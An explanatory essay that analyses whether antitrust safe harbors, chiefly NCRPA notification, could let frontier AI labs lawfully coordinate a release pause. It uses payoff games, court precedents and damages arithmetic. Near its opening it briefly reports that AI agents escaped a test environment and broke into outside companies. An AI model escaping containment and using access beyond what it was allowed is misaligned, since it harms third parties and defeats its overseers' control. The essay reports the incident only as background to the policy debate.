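# Whether Notification-Based Antitrust Safe Harbors Could Support Coordinated Pauses in Frontier AI Releases

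## What a coordinated release pause is and why antitrust law bears on it

A coordinated release pause is an agreement between two or more frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, to delay releasing finished models to customers. The delay would allow time for testing, for better safeguards, and for governments and software makers to prepare. Antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, bears on such a pause because the labs compete directly with one another, and cartels typically raise prices by agreeing to hold back products.

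The question was mostly academic before 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the labs to slow down together, three rival executives publicly agreed the same day, and within a week paying subscribers sued four companies over what they called an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

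### Why a lab might wait only if the others do

Appeals to individual labs to pause have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no lab stopped. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

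To illustrate the difficulty, suppose two labs, A and B, each have a finished model and must either hold it for six months or release it now. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first and higher numbers being better.

| | B waits | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both labs do better if both wait than if both release. But A gains a point by releasing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 1 instead of 0 if B releases. B faces the same choice, so both release and end up with 1 each. Axios called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, and this is how one works. A promise to wait does little to help, because each lab still gains a point by breaking it. Waiting becomes the better choice only if releasing early carries a penalty of more than one point.

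The game changes if releasing alone is worth 2 rather than 4, for example because a disaster caused by an undertested model would hurt its maker too. A then prefers to wait if B waits (3 against 2) and to release if B releases (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* and releasing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A waits only when *p* is above one half. Good evidence that B is waiting would therefore be enough to make A wait, without any penalty for releasing.

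Which version fits the labs depends largely on how much danger they think they face. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that each choose a development speed, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern that neither firm can improve on by changing course alone) among strategies that depend only on where the two firms and safety research currently stand. At middling risk both racing and restraint are equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. An agreement therefore seems to matter most at middling risk, where the firms could end up either racing or holding back. At high risk they would hold back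 without an agreement, and at low risk they would either need penalties to make one hold or not want one at all.

That last possibility matters because the case for a coordinated pause assumes that labs prefer joint waiting to joint racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which this assumption is false in each round, because two unsafe players earn 2 each while two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two safe players earn more only if the risk that a player accumulates through unsafe play can exceed about 13 percent. A lab that puts its own risk well below a threshold like this would rather release than wait, even if its rivals would wait too, so it faces no dilemma that a coordinated pause could solve.

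How far ahead or behind each player is also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states rather than two firms, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In the model, the incentive to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly level. Under some conditions, the leader prefers to pause while the laggard keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. If labs behave similarly, a pause among the top two or three could fail because the next lab keeps racing.

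### Three ways of slowing down

Public discussion in 2026 conflated several things a lab might do. A release pause delays customers' access to a finished model, but the lab can keep using that model internally and training the next one. A development pause halts training or research. Pacing, the labs' own word, means slowing improvements in capabilities without stopping development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still argued for a slower pace but called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic's own institute had gone further in June, saying the company expected it would slow down or temporarily pause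 if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead). The offer therefore changed during the year, and neither version was simply an offer to withhold finished products.

A practical advantage of a release pause is that anyone can see whether a model is on sale. A pause should also help against misuse by customers. It does much less about the danger Amodei listed first, that AI systems will speed up the building of their successors, because that happens inside the lab. It could also make cooperation more fragile. In a variant of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let a firm's progress stay hidden until deployment. They found that the longer it stays hidden, the more attractive it is to stop cooperating, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A release pause keeps progress hidden for longer, unless the labs also let someone inspect their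 unreleased models.

The three differ less for antitrust purposes than for safety. An output restriction is an agreement among competitors to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) counts limits on development as well as on availability as output restrictions. An agreement to do any of the three could qualify. A release pause is probably the clearest case, because the product already exists and customers would pay for it.

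### When waiting becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Each of these requires at least two parties. A lab that decides on its own to hold back a model does not violate Section 1, even if the delay is long or customers object. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI acted alone when it decided to pause its training after the July break-in.

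Several labs waiting at the same time isn't enough to make an agreement either. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court case, for the point that firms don't conspire merely by watching and matching one another. But an agreement doesn't have to be written down. Under the Justice Department's manual on criminal antitrust cases, which Felstead also quotes, an "understanding or meeting of the minds" counts, and the agreement itself is the offense, whether or not anyone has acted on it.

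The statement "We will wait if you will" falls between a unilateral decision and an agreement. On its own, it is an offer. If rivals publicly agree, a plaintiff can argue that they have accepted it. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers' complaint draws on public statements of this kind. The subscribers do not object to a lab slowing down by itself.

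In the first version of the payoff example, the labs needed a penalty for releasing early. In the second, each lab needed evidence that the other was waiting. Felstead observes that commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection would make a pause work, but would also prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding is harder to prove in court but also less likely to hold.

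### How courts judge an agreement, and who can bring a case

Since the *Standard Oil* case of 1911, courts have taken Section 1 to forbid only unreasonable restraints, according to Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline*. Read literally, the section would forbid almost any business contract. Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, some agreements among competitors are illegal whatever their justification. These include price fixing, market division and, ordinarily, output restrictions. The plaintiff still has to prove that the agreement existed. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that such agreements are so likely to harm competition that a full inquiry is not worthwhile. The opinion left room for two exceptions, which Felstead's paper describes. A court may decline to apply the rule if judges have little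 experience with the type of arrangement, or if the industry needs some restraints among competitors to have a product at all, as a sports league needs common rules. AI labs could plausibly invoke the first exception, but the second seems unlikely to apply because they already release models without any such agreement.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Courts also use an abbreviated "quick look" when the harm is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. Defendants sometimes win under the rule of reason, but the inquiry is long and depends on detailed facts. Only benefits to competition count, such as a better product or an earlier release, and a lower chance of catastrophe is not obviously one of them. Antitrust experts disagreed about this in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber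 of Commerce, a business lobby. One thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate safety cooperation. Another objected that weighing lost competition against safety was beyond the antitrust agencies' competence and arguably barred by Supreme Court precedent.

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a case:

- The Justice Department can sue in civil court, and it alone can bring federal criminal charges. *A Primer On Antitrust Law Fundamentals* gives the maximum penalties as ten years in prison for individuals and, for a corporation, $100 million per violation, with an alternative fine tied to twice the gain.
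- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency, can bring civil cases, including under its own statute against "unfair methods of competition."
- State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' antitrust laws.
- Private plaintiffs, such as customers, can sue for their losses and for a court order against the conduct.

A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit normally recovers treble damages, three times the proven loss. If subscribers proved that an unlawful six-month delay had cost them $200 million, the labs would owe them $600 million plus reasonable attorneys' fees. Detrebling, a statutory reduction to the actual loss, would reduce the damages to $200 million. According to FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws*, the risk of treble damages and the cost of defending the suit together deter many firms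 more than the threat of prosecution does.

The number of possible plaintiffs matters for a pause because no single official can stop them all from suing. Felstead points out that federal decisions about whom to prosecute do not bind state attorneys general. Those decisions also do not prevent subscribers from bringing private suits.

### Four kinds of protection

The law has several ways to reduce this exposure. In the 2026 debate, people often called them all "waivers," but they differ in what a firm must do and what protection it gets.

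| Protection | What the firm must do | What the firm gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | Tell the government about the agreement; no approval necessary | Reduced exposure in court, such as the rule of reason and detrebling |
| Advance review | Submit a specific proposal and wait for an answer | A statement of whether the agency presently intends to challenge it |
| General agency guidance | Read the published guidance and keep within it | A forecast of how the agencies will analyze the conduct |
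| Exemption | Meet the conditions in a statute | Removal of the specified conduct from antitrust liability |

The main American example of notification is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 (NCRPA), which covers certain joint ventures. Companies can seek advance review through a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC. As an example of an exemption, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites a 2015 statute that lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats without violating the antitrust laws.

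Notification and exemption are statutory, so they can change what a private plaintiff can win. Exemption removes the claim, while notification only reduces what the plaintiff can recover. That is a much smaller benefit, but a firm gets it without having to persuade an official that its agreement is a good idea. A business review letter requires more of the firm beforehand and, strictly speaking, tells it only what the Justice Department currently intends to do. The letter might still be worth having, since a lab that has shown the government its plan and received a favorable answer is in a better position than one that kept quiet.

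Guidance is easier for a firm to use than other forms of antitrust protection, but it is also easier to lose. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. By July 2026 they were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

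Most of the experts in the Chamber's November survey opposed an exemption for AI safety cooperation but saw value in guidance, and some specifically favored business review letters. One preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it when it is no longer useful. That flexibility is a risk for labs, since a pause agreed under one set of officials might come to court under another. Another respondent gave a more basic reason for caution, which was that industries have often used safety as cover for setting standards that suppress competition. This concern applies to every row of the table.

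## How courts have treated rivals who held back products for a public purpose

Without a safe harbor, labs that agreed to pause releases would have to defend the agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which subscribers invoked against four AI companies in September 2026. The labs would presumably argue that they were protecting the public. Engineers, universities and carmakers have defended joint restraints by citing goals other than profit. Most of these defenses have failed, though a few arguments remain open.

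### Public safety as a defense

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers adopted a code of ethics that barred its members from bidding against one another on price. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing a fee, and could discuss a fee with another engineer only if those talks failed. The government sued in 1972. The society answered that price competition would push engineers toward cheap and careless designs that would endanger the public.

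In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the society without deciding whether competitive bidding led to unsafe work, as the society claimed. The trial court had made no finding on that question, and the justices agreed that it did not need one. Much of the case for a pause by AI labs consists of evidence that frontier models are dangerous, and under this ruling a court might never weigh that evidence.

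Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the rule of reason lets courts consider only arguments about a restraint's effect on competition, even if other arguments for it are reasonable. Congress has already chosen competition as policy, on the theory that buyers who can choose among sellers will get better quality and safety as well as lower prices. Stevens acknowledged that competition might sometimes fail to produce these results, but held that courts may not inquire into whether it does. An industry that thinks competition is wrong for it should ask Congress for an exemption, and Congress had granted several, including for farm cooperatives and insurance.

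He also rejected an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people if badly made, so such an exception would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute."

Congress seemed to agree with the society, since a federal law told government agencies to hire engineers by much the same method that the society's code required. The Court replied that one buyer's choice not to seek competing prices gives sellers no right to impose that choice on all other buyers. By the same reasoning, an AI pause does not become lawful because officials praise it or decline to buy untested models.

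Labs might argue that a pause would only delay competition. The society made a similar argument, saying that its code regulated only the timing of competition because engineer and client did eventually bargain over the fee. It cited a 1918 decision that upheld a Chicago exchange's rule on after-hours prices. The Court rejected this argument for two reasons: bargaining between one seller and one buyer is not rivalry between sellers, and the exchange's rule had survived because the earlier Court thought it helped competition. The first reason would not apply to a release pause, since the labs would go back to competing for the same customers afterwards. Under the second, however, the labs would still have to show that the delay itself improved competition, and during a pause customers could not buy the new models from any of the labs involved.

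Stevens noted in the opinion that courts had upheld safety-related limits on how a product is marketed, as long as the limits did not harm competition and were secondary to a real aim of protecting the public or avoiding liability. But his example, *Tripoli v. Wella*, concerned one manufacturer's limits on its own distributors, not a pact among rivals. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, would have left open whether the rule of reason could ever count benefits other than competition, at least for the professions. He still voted against the society because its ban was much broader than its stated purpose. The ban stopped a client from consulting several engineers together even if the client had given each of them full details of the project.

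The final injunction restricted the society's speech as well as its conduct. It barred the society from issuing any official opinion or guideline that called competitive bidding unethical, and the Court found no First Amendment violation. If a court found that labs had unlawfully agreed to a pause, it could plausibly restrict joint statements that racing to release models is irresponsible.

### When an output restriction gets a fuller hearing

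All of this assumes that a court would apply the rule of reason to the labs, but courts ordinarily apply the per se rule to output restrictions. The main precedent for avoiding the per se rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984), which concerned limits on televised college football.

In 1951 the NCAA, the association that governs American college sports, declared a moratorium on televised games while researchers studied whether television was hurting ticket sales. It then limited each team to two television appearances a season. When the University of Pennsylvania announced that it would televise all its home games anyway, the NCAA declared it a member in bad standing, and the four colleges due to play there refused to come. Pennsylvania gave in. The NCAA was still limiting broadcasts thirty years later, when the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia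 sued. A judge who is told that an AI pause will be brief might reasonably ask what would prevent it from leading to lasting limits too.

The Court declined to hold the television plan per se illegal, but only because a sports league needs some common rules. It expressly did not rely on judges' lack of experience with such arrangements, the exception that labs could more plausibly invoke. In a footnote, it accepted that inexperience is a reason for caution about extending the per se rule, but added that limits on price and output are generally suspect enough for the rule to apply regardless of an industry's special features. Labs therefore have a much weaker argument for avoiding the per se rule.

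The NCAA's television plan failed even under the fuller review. The trial court had found that colleges would televise many more games without the plan, and that its limit on games made networks pay more. The NCAA therefore had a "heavy burden" to show some offsetting benefit to competition, and the universities did not have to prove that it had market power (the ability to raise prices above the competitive level).

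The NCAA first argued that its television plan protected ticket sales. But the networks were showing games during all the hours when colleges played, and in any case the Court did not consider it legitimate to shield ticket sales from a more attractive alternative. The NCAA also argued that the plan kept teams evenly matched. The Court found it badly designed for this, since it restricted one source of a college's income but not its spending on football. The Court also considered it "well settled that good motives will not validate an otherwise anticompetitive practice."

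A release pause would reduce output by design, at least temporarily, so a court could quickly find harm and turn to whether the pause had helped competition. In *NCAA v. Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) again applied the rule of reason to the NCAA, in a case about limits on education-related benefits for athletes. The Court repeated the theory that market forces allocate resources best, and refused to treat the NCAA more leniently on account of its social goals.

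### Carmakers that waited for one another

The smog case, unlike those over engineers' fees and football broadcasts, involved rivals holding back a new technology. By the early 1950s researchers had identified cars as a major cause of smog, and on July 1, 1955 the American carmakers signed an agreement to share patents and technical data on pollution controls. They also agreed, through an engineering committee, not to publish their development data and not to offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described these terms in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) and treated the patent-sharing agreement itself as lawful. The requirement of unanimous consent is the closest parallel to a coordinated release pause, since it gave each company a veto over its rivals' releases.

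Fifteen states later alleged, in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), that General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors had used this arrangement to delay pollution controls. The states said the companies had agreed to install controls only on a common date, and had agreed at least three times to try to postpone installation. One of the devices was positive crankcase ventilation, which sends gases that leak past the pistons back into the engine to burn. According to the states, the companies could have fitted it to 1962 models nationwide, and some were willing to, but in 1961 they all agreed to wait until the 1963 models outside California. The states also alleged that in late 1962 and 1963 the companies agreed to delay an improved version that California's pollution board had indicated it would require. The claims never went to trial.

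The federal government had moved first. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. In January 1969 the Justice Department brought a civil suit, charging that the automakers and their trade association had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying patents on them. The companies denied wrongdoing. Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, according to Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy*. Felstead similarly argues that the mere risk of litigation discourages AI labs from doing safety work that a court might well have allowed.

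The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) records that several states, cities and counties tried to join the case to block the settlement. They wanted a trial or an admission of liability to help them win treble damages in their own suits. The carmakers would not sign a settlement that included an admission, and the judge did not let the objectors join. But he ordered the Justice Department to preserve the grand jury evidence so that damage claimants could seek it by subpoena. The decree took effect in October 1969, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed the following March.

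The 1969 decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary published with the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981). In that ruling, the judge threw out a deal between the Justice Department and the carmakers to let parts of the decree lapse. The department had skipped legally required public procedures, and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had objected.

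The replacement, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), ran for five years and drew its lines more finely:

| Type of agreement between carmakers | Treatment under the 1982 decree |
| --- | --- |
| To delay installing a pollution control, or to limit each company's own choice of date | Forbidden |
| Not to file individual statements with regulators | Forbidden |
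| To restrict publicity about research on controls, or to value outsiders' patents jointly | File a copy with the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| To do joint research and development that is otherwise lawful | Allowed |

The carmakers had a duty to notify the department, but filing a copy of an agreement gave them no safe harbor. The decree specified that the department could still bring a civil or criminal case later, even if it did nothing when it received the agreement.

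The carmakers in the smog case allegedly held back a device that protected the public, while labs in an AI pause would hold back a product to protect the public from its risks. This difference would probably make labs more sympathetic defendants, but the decree banned agreements on installation dates without any exception for good reasons. A pause would also withhold a protection if the new model resists misuse better than the one it replaces. Labs could point out that the carmakers settled, so the case shows what the government was willing to challenge but leaves open whether a court would have found the delay illegal.

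### Recent disputes over environmental goals

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet emissions standards stricter than those the Trump administration was planning. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry that summer, mainly into whether the companies had agreed with one another or had each dealt separately with the state. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. That June, John Elias, a career lawyer in the Antitrust Division, told the House Judiciary Committee that the division's political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The department disputed his account.

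The inquiry produced no ruling, so it is weak evidence about the law. It does suggest that labs would be safer making separate commitments to a government than making them to each other, though they might still face an investigation if a different government disliked the result.

*Texas v. BlackRock* is closer to a pause because the alleged aim was to reduce output. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three asset managers with large holdings in competing coal producers. The states alleged that the managers had used their shares and their membership in climate initiatives to press the producers to mine less coal, and that this raised prices. In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC, which are not parties to the case, filed a statement of interest supporting the states. In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss most of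 the claims.

The ruling did not establish that the managers had coordinated anything, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the allegations are true. The managers denied coordinating. Shareholders who press companies to produce less are also in a different position from rivals who agree to cut output. But the federal agencies backed a suit against an alleged output cut whose stated purpose was to limit climate change, and labs have no obvious reason to expect better treatment for a different public purpose.

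### Harm to people who never bought the product

The best argument for treating AI differently starts from the theory behind *Professional Engineers*, that competition produces safety because buyers can choose the safer product. This works only if buyers bear the risk. If someone uses a model to attack a power grid, most of the victims won't be customers of the lab that built it. The customers have little reason to pay extra for a more cautious lab, so competition rewards whichever lab skips the testing. Felstead thinks that because catastrophic risks fall largely on people outside any transaction, a court might view a monitored pause triggered by test results more favorably.

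This is a standard and strong economic argument about externalities (costs that a transaction imposes on outsiders). The legal problem is that the engineers could make the same argument, because people who drive across a bridge did not choose its designer. Stevens considered harm "to the public at large" and still held that courts cannot protect people from it by giving manufacturers monopoly privileges.

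Arguments about harm to third parties have also failed when plaintiffs used them against companies. After the smog decree, states and cities asked a court to order the carmakers to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. An appeals court had already rejected their claims for damages. In 1973 the U.S. District Court dismissed 34 cases, although it assumed that there had been some agreement to delay controls. The judge accused the plaintiffs of trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form." He reasoned that smog came from the sale and use of cars, and that people who breathed it might have a claim for nuisance, but that antitrust law exists to protect a free marketplace.

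If harm to bystanders cannot support an antitrust remedy against a delay, it is hard to see why avoiding that harm should excuse a delay. But this inference rests on a single trial court's ruling on remedies, and it carries much less weight than *Professional Engineers*.

The remaining difference from *Professional Engineers* is the size of the harm. Stevens's reasoning does not depend on how large the danger is, but he was considering dangers such as badly designed bridges, not one that could kill millions of people. A judge who believed AI posed a danger on that scale might look for a way to distinguish the case. The labs could help by arguing that a pause protects competition. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so restraint preserves the market in which they compete.

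A related argument has already failed once. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in NCAA v. Board of Regents that the appeals court had treated the NCAA's concern for evenly matched teams as a claim that "competition will destroy the market," and rejected it as contrary to the Sherman Act. The comparison is inexact because the NCAA was trying to keep football games interesting, but a lab's lawyers would be taking a large risk if they relied on a court to make that distinction.

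The argument has a better chance in Congress, where Stevens said arguments of this kind belong. The government conceded in the engineers' case that the society could still try to influence government action, so labs could presumably jointly ask for a law requiring a pause. Felstead points out that obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy.

### Whether a pause could increase demand

The labs would have a more promising defense if they accepted the Court's focus on competition and argued that safety promotes it. For example, if many hospitals and banks avoid frontier models because they cannot tell which ones are safe, a common testing standard might lead them to start buying, which would raise total sales.

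The football opinion gives this some support. The justices thought college football was more popular than comparable minor-league sports because of its academic character, which depended on rules such as not paying players. They reasoned that only a joint rule could preserve this character, since a college that adopted the rule alone might soon be unable to compete on the field. They considered the result good for competition because it gave fans and athletes more choice. A lab that tests for longer than its rivals is in much the same position as a college that alone refuses to pay its players.

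But a pause also reduces sales, and the gain in demand would have to outweigh that loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new model would have 10 million users a month. A six-month pause then loses 60 million user-months. If greater confidence raises use by 10 percent afterwards, the gain is 1 million user-months per month, and making up the loss takes five years. Frontier models are usually superseded long before that. A six-week pause would take 15 months to make up. This calculation somewhat understates the case for a pause, because some users would keep using an older model in the meantime and confidence might carry over to later models. Even so, the demand argument seems much stronger for short delays.

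The Court reasoned similarly about football. If the television plan had made the product better or cheaper to sell, output should have risen and prices fallen, but the trial court had found the reverse. Labs would need evidence of similar market effects, such as sales to customers who had stayed away over safety concerns until the testing was done.

The labs would also have to show that the pause produced the extra demand. A shared test or certificate could reassure the same customers while leaving each lab free to release a model as soon as it passed. One respondent in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought a standard-setting organization might be able to address safety concerns within existing law. In the football case, the appeals court held that even if keeping teams evenly matched was a legitimate goal, the NCAA could have pursued it by less restrictive means. A court could easily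 reach the same conclusion about a pause, unless the labs could explain why customers or testers needed every lab to wait.

Labs would most naturally explain the delay as a minor part of another project they are allowed to undertake together. Courts call this an ancillary restraint. Stevens traced the idea to an English case of 1711, in which the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The court upheld the promise because, although it restricted trade, it also made bakeries easier to sell. Similarly, labs that test one another's unreleased models might agree to delay each release only until testing is finished. Felstead sees at least a colorable argument for applying the rule of reason if an independent auditor runs objective tests.

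The smog decree suggests a limit to this argument. It let the carmakers do research together, but each had to decide for itself when to install what the research produced. An agreement to wait for a joint test to finish is arguably part of the research, but an agreement to keep waiting after the results are in looks much more like an agreement on release dates.

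## What a filing under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects

Under the NCRPA, rivals who do research together in a qualifying joint venture avoid the per se rule, and if they notify the government, they also avoid treble damages. AI labs that tested one another's unreleased models could probably claim both protections. A promise to keep those models off the market until the testing ended would probably fall outside the act, because Congress excluded agreements that restrict what a venture's members sell.

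### A law meant to speed up research

In the early 1980s American firms were losing ground to foreign competitors in electronics and other technologies. Japan's trade ministry organized joint research among Japanese companies and could exempt them from antimonopoly law. American companies formed few such ventures. According to Wright's 1986 article, *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, the law's supporters blamed this on the threat of treble antitrust damages. An assistant secretary of commerce testified that no major company's lawyers would let its chief executive take the risk.

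The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a research venture in Texas whose shareholders included Boeing and Kodak. A prominent plaintiffs' law firm threatened each participant with an antitrust suit, and MCC's founders said many companies had hesitated to join. MCC still went ahead, with $600 million from its shareholders. Justice Department officials testified that legal uncertainty was holding ventures back, but they could not name one it had stopped. The department had never challenged a research venture that had no added restraints. Some law professors argued that antitrust law was already permissive enough, but Congress paid them little attention.

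The U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1984), which resulted from bills that passed the House 417 to 0 and the Senate 97 to 0, covered only research and development. The U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* (1993) extended it to joint production, and a 2004 law added organizations that write voluntary technical standards.

Supporters expected the act to speed up innovation, so it is an awkward fit for an agreement to slow down. House and Senate negotiators explained the final bill in a conference report, which a court might consult if it found the text unclear. According to Wright, the negotiators considered it highly anticompetitive for a venture's members to agree to slow innovation or to unreasonably discourage commercial use of the venture's results.

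### How a filing works

The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, now sections 4301 to 4306 of title 15 of the United States Code, sets out the filing procedure. If three labs sign a written agreement on March 1 to test one another's unreleased models, they have 90 days, until May 30, to file. Any one of them can file for the whole venture by notifying the Attorney General and the FTC at the same time.

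The notification names the parties and describes the venture's "nature and objectives." A production venture must also disclose the nationality of its members and of anyone who controls them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* calls for little more than a letter, a draft of the public notice, and the name of someone who can approve the notice's final wording.

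If the labs file on May 1, the agencies have until May 31 to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice lists the labs and describes their planned work in general terms. Damages protection begins on publication or, if the agencies miss the deadline, 30 days after they receive the filing. The rest of the filing stays exempt from public records requests. The labs see the notice before publication and can withdraw their filing then, but they lose the protection if they do.

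Wright notes that a filing need not describe a venture's specific research activities. But the U.S. Department of Justice has warned that damages protection depends on whether the notification is adequate, and the act limits damages only for conduct within the notification's scope. If labs filed for "AI safety research" and then delayed a release together, the filing might not cover the delay. To have any chance of covering it, they would have to describe the delay to the two agencies most likely to sue them over it.

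When a lab joins or leaves, the venture has another 90 days to report the change. If it hasn't reported a new member by then, every member loses the protection, according to Wright's account of the conference report. New activities need a supplemental filing, though the activities already disclosed stay protected in the meantime.

If the labs end up in court, they cannot argue that the government's silence amounted to consent, because the act bars both sides from using the agencies' response to a filing as evidence on the antitrust claim.

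Detrebling applies only to claims filed after the notification takes effect. Subscribers sued four AI companies in September 2026, before any such notification had taken effect, so a later one would not reduce the damages on those claims. But the act does not require the conduct itself to come after the notification. A notification could therefore seemingly cover earlier conduct within its scope, as long as nobody had sued over it yet.

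### What is automatic and what needs a filing

A venture that meets the act's definition gets some of its benefits without telling anyone.

| | Qualifying venture that does not file | Qualifying venture that files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal test | Rule of reason | Rule of reason |
| Damages if it loses | Three times the loss | The actual loss, plus interest |
| Plaintiff's legal fees if it loses | It pays them | It pays them |
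| Its own legal fees if it wins | Plaintiff pays if the suit was frivolous, unreasonable, baseless or in bad faith | Same |
| Court order to stop | Possible | Possible |
| Government suit | Possible | Possible |

The rule of reason applies under state antitrust laws as well as federal ones. But Felstead points out that this part of the act protects people "making or performing a contract" to carry out a joint venture. Chief executives who answer one another's public statements may have formed an agreement under the Sherman Act without making such a contract. Without a written agreement, the 90-day filing period would also have no start date.

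The act probably does not revive the engineers' safety defense either. It requires courts to consider all relevant factors "affecting competition," and Wright mentions doubts about whether these factors include benefits with no direct link to competition.

A pause would also do badly on some of the factors that do count, because it needs most of the leading labs to take part. The main concern in the conference report was that a venture would include too many of the firms able to do the research, leaving too few independent efforts. William Baxter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought a venture with 15 to 20 percent of the relevant research was harmless. The negotiators thought a venture was unlikely to be too big if four or five others of the same size could exist alongside it. They accepted that a whole industry might sometimes need to join, but only where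 a smaller venture could not achieve the same efficiencies.

The act lets courts consider worldwide capacity when they define a market. Labs could point to strong Chinese developers as evidence that customers would have alternatives during a pause. But this argument also suggests that the pause would achieve little.

*Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* (1979), which Wright treats as the leading case on joint research before the act, shows how a delay can fail under the rule of reason. General Electric developed a new camera flash in the late 1960s and asked Kodak to make cameras for it. Kodak agreed to a joint project on condition that General Electric tell no other camera maker about the invention. A federal appeals court found enough evidence for a jury to hold the arrangement illegal. General Electric had kept a desirable product off the market for two years, with no technical justification,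 to suit Kodak. Labs waiting for safety test results would have a much better reason, but they would still have to show that consumers gained from the arrangement.

### What detrebling is worth

Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month for AI models, and a pause reduces the value they get by 10 percent for three months. Each subscriber loses $2 a month, for a total loss of $300 million across all subscribers, which a court would ordinarily treble to $900 million in an antitrust case. If the labs had an effective notification covering the pause, they would owe $300 million plus interest and the subscribers' legal fees.

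The interest normally runs from the earliest date of injury until judgment. At an assumed rate of 4 percent, it would add $12 million a year. Even with that interest, the labs would owe far less than they would under treble damages. If they thought the subscribers had a one-in-five chance of winning, the filing would cut the expected damages from $180 million to $60 million, before interest and fees.

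The 10 percent is the least certain number here, because subscribers would still have had the older model and a court would have to estimate how much better an unreleased one would have been for them. A business that could trace lost profits to the delay might claim much more per customer.

Still, these subscribers together pay $1 billion a month, so even the trebled award is less than one month's revenue. A lab's lawyers might worry more about years of litigation, or about cases that detrebling does not cover.

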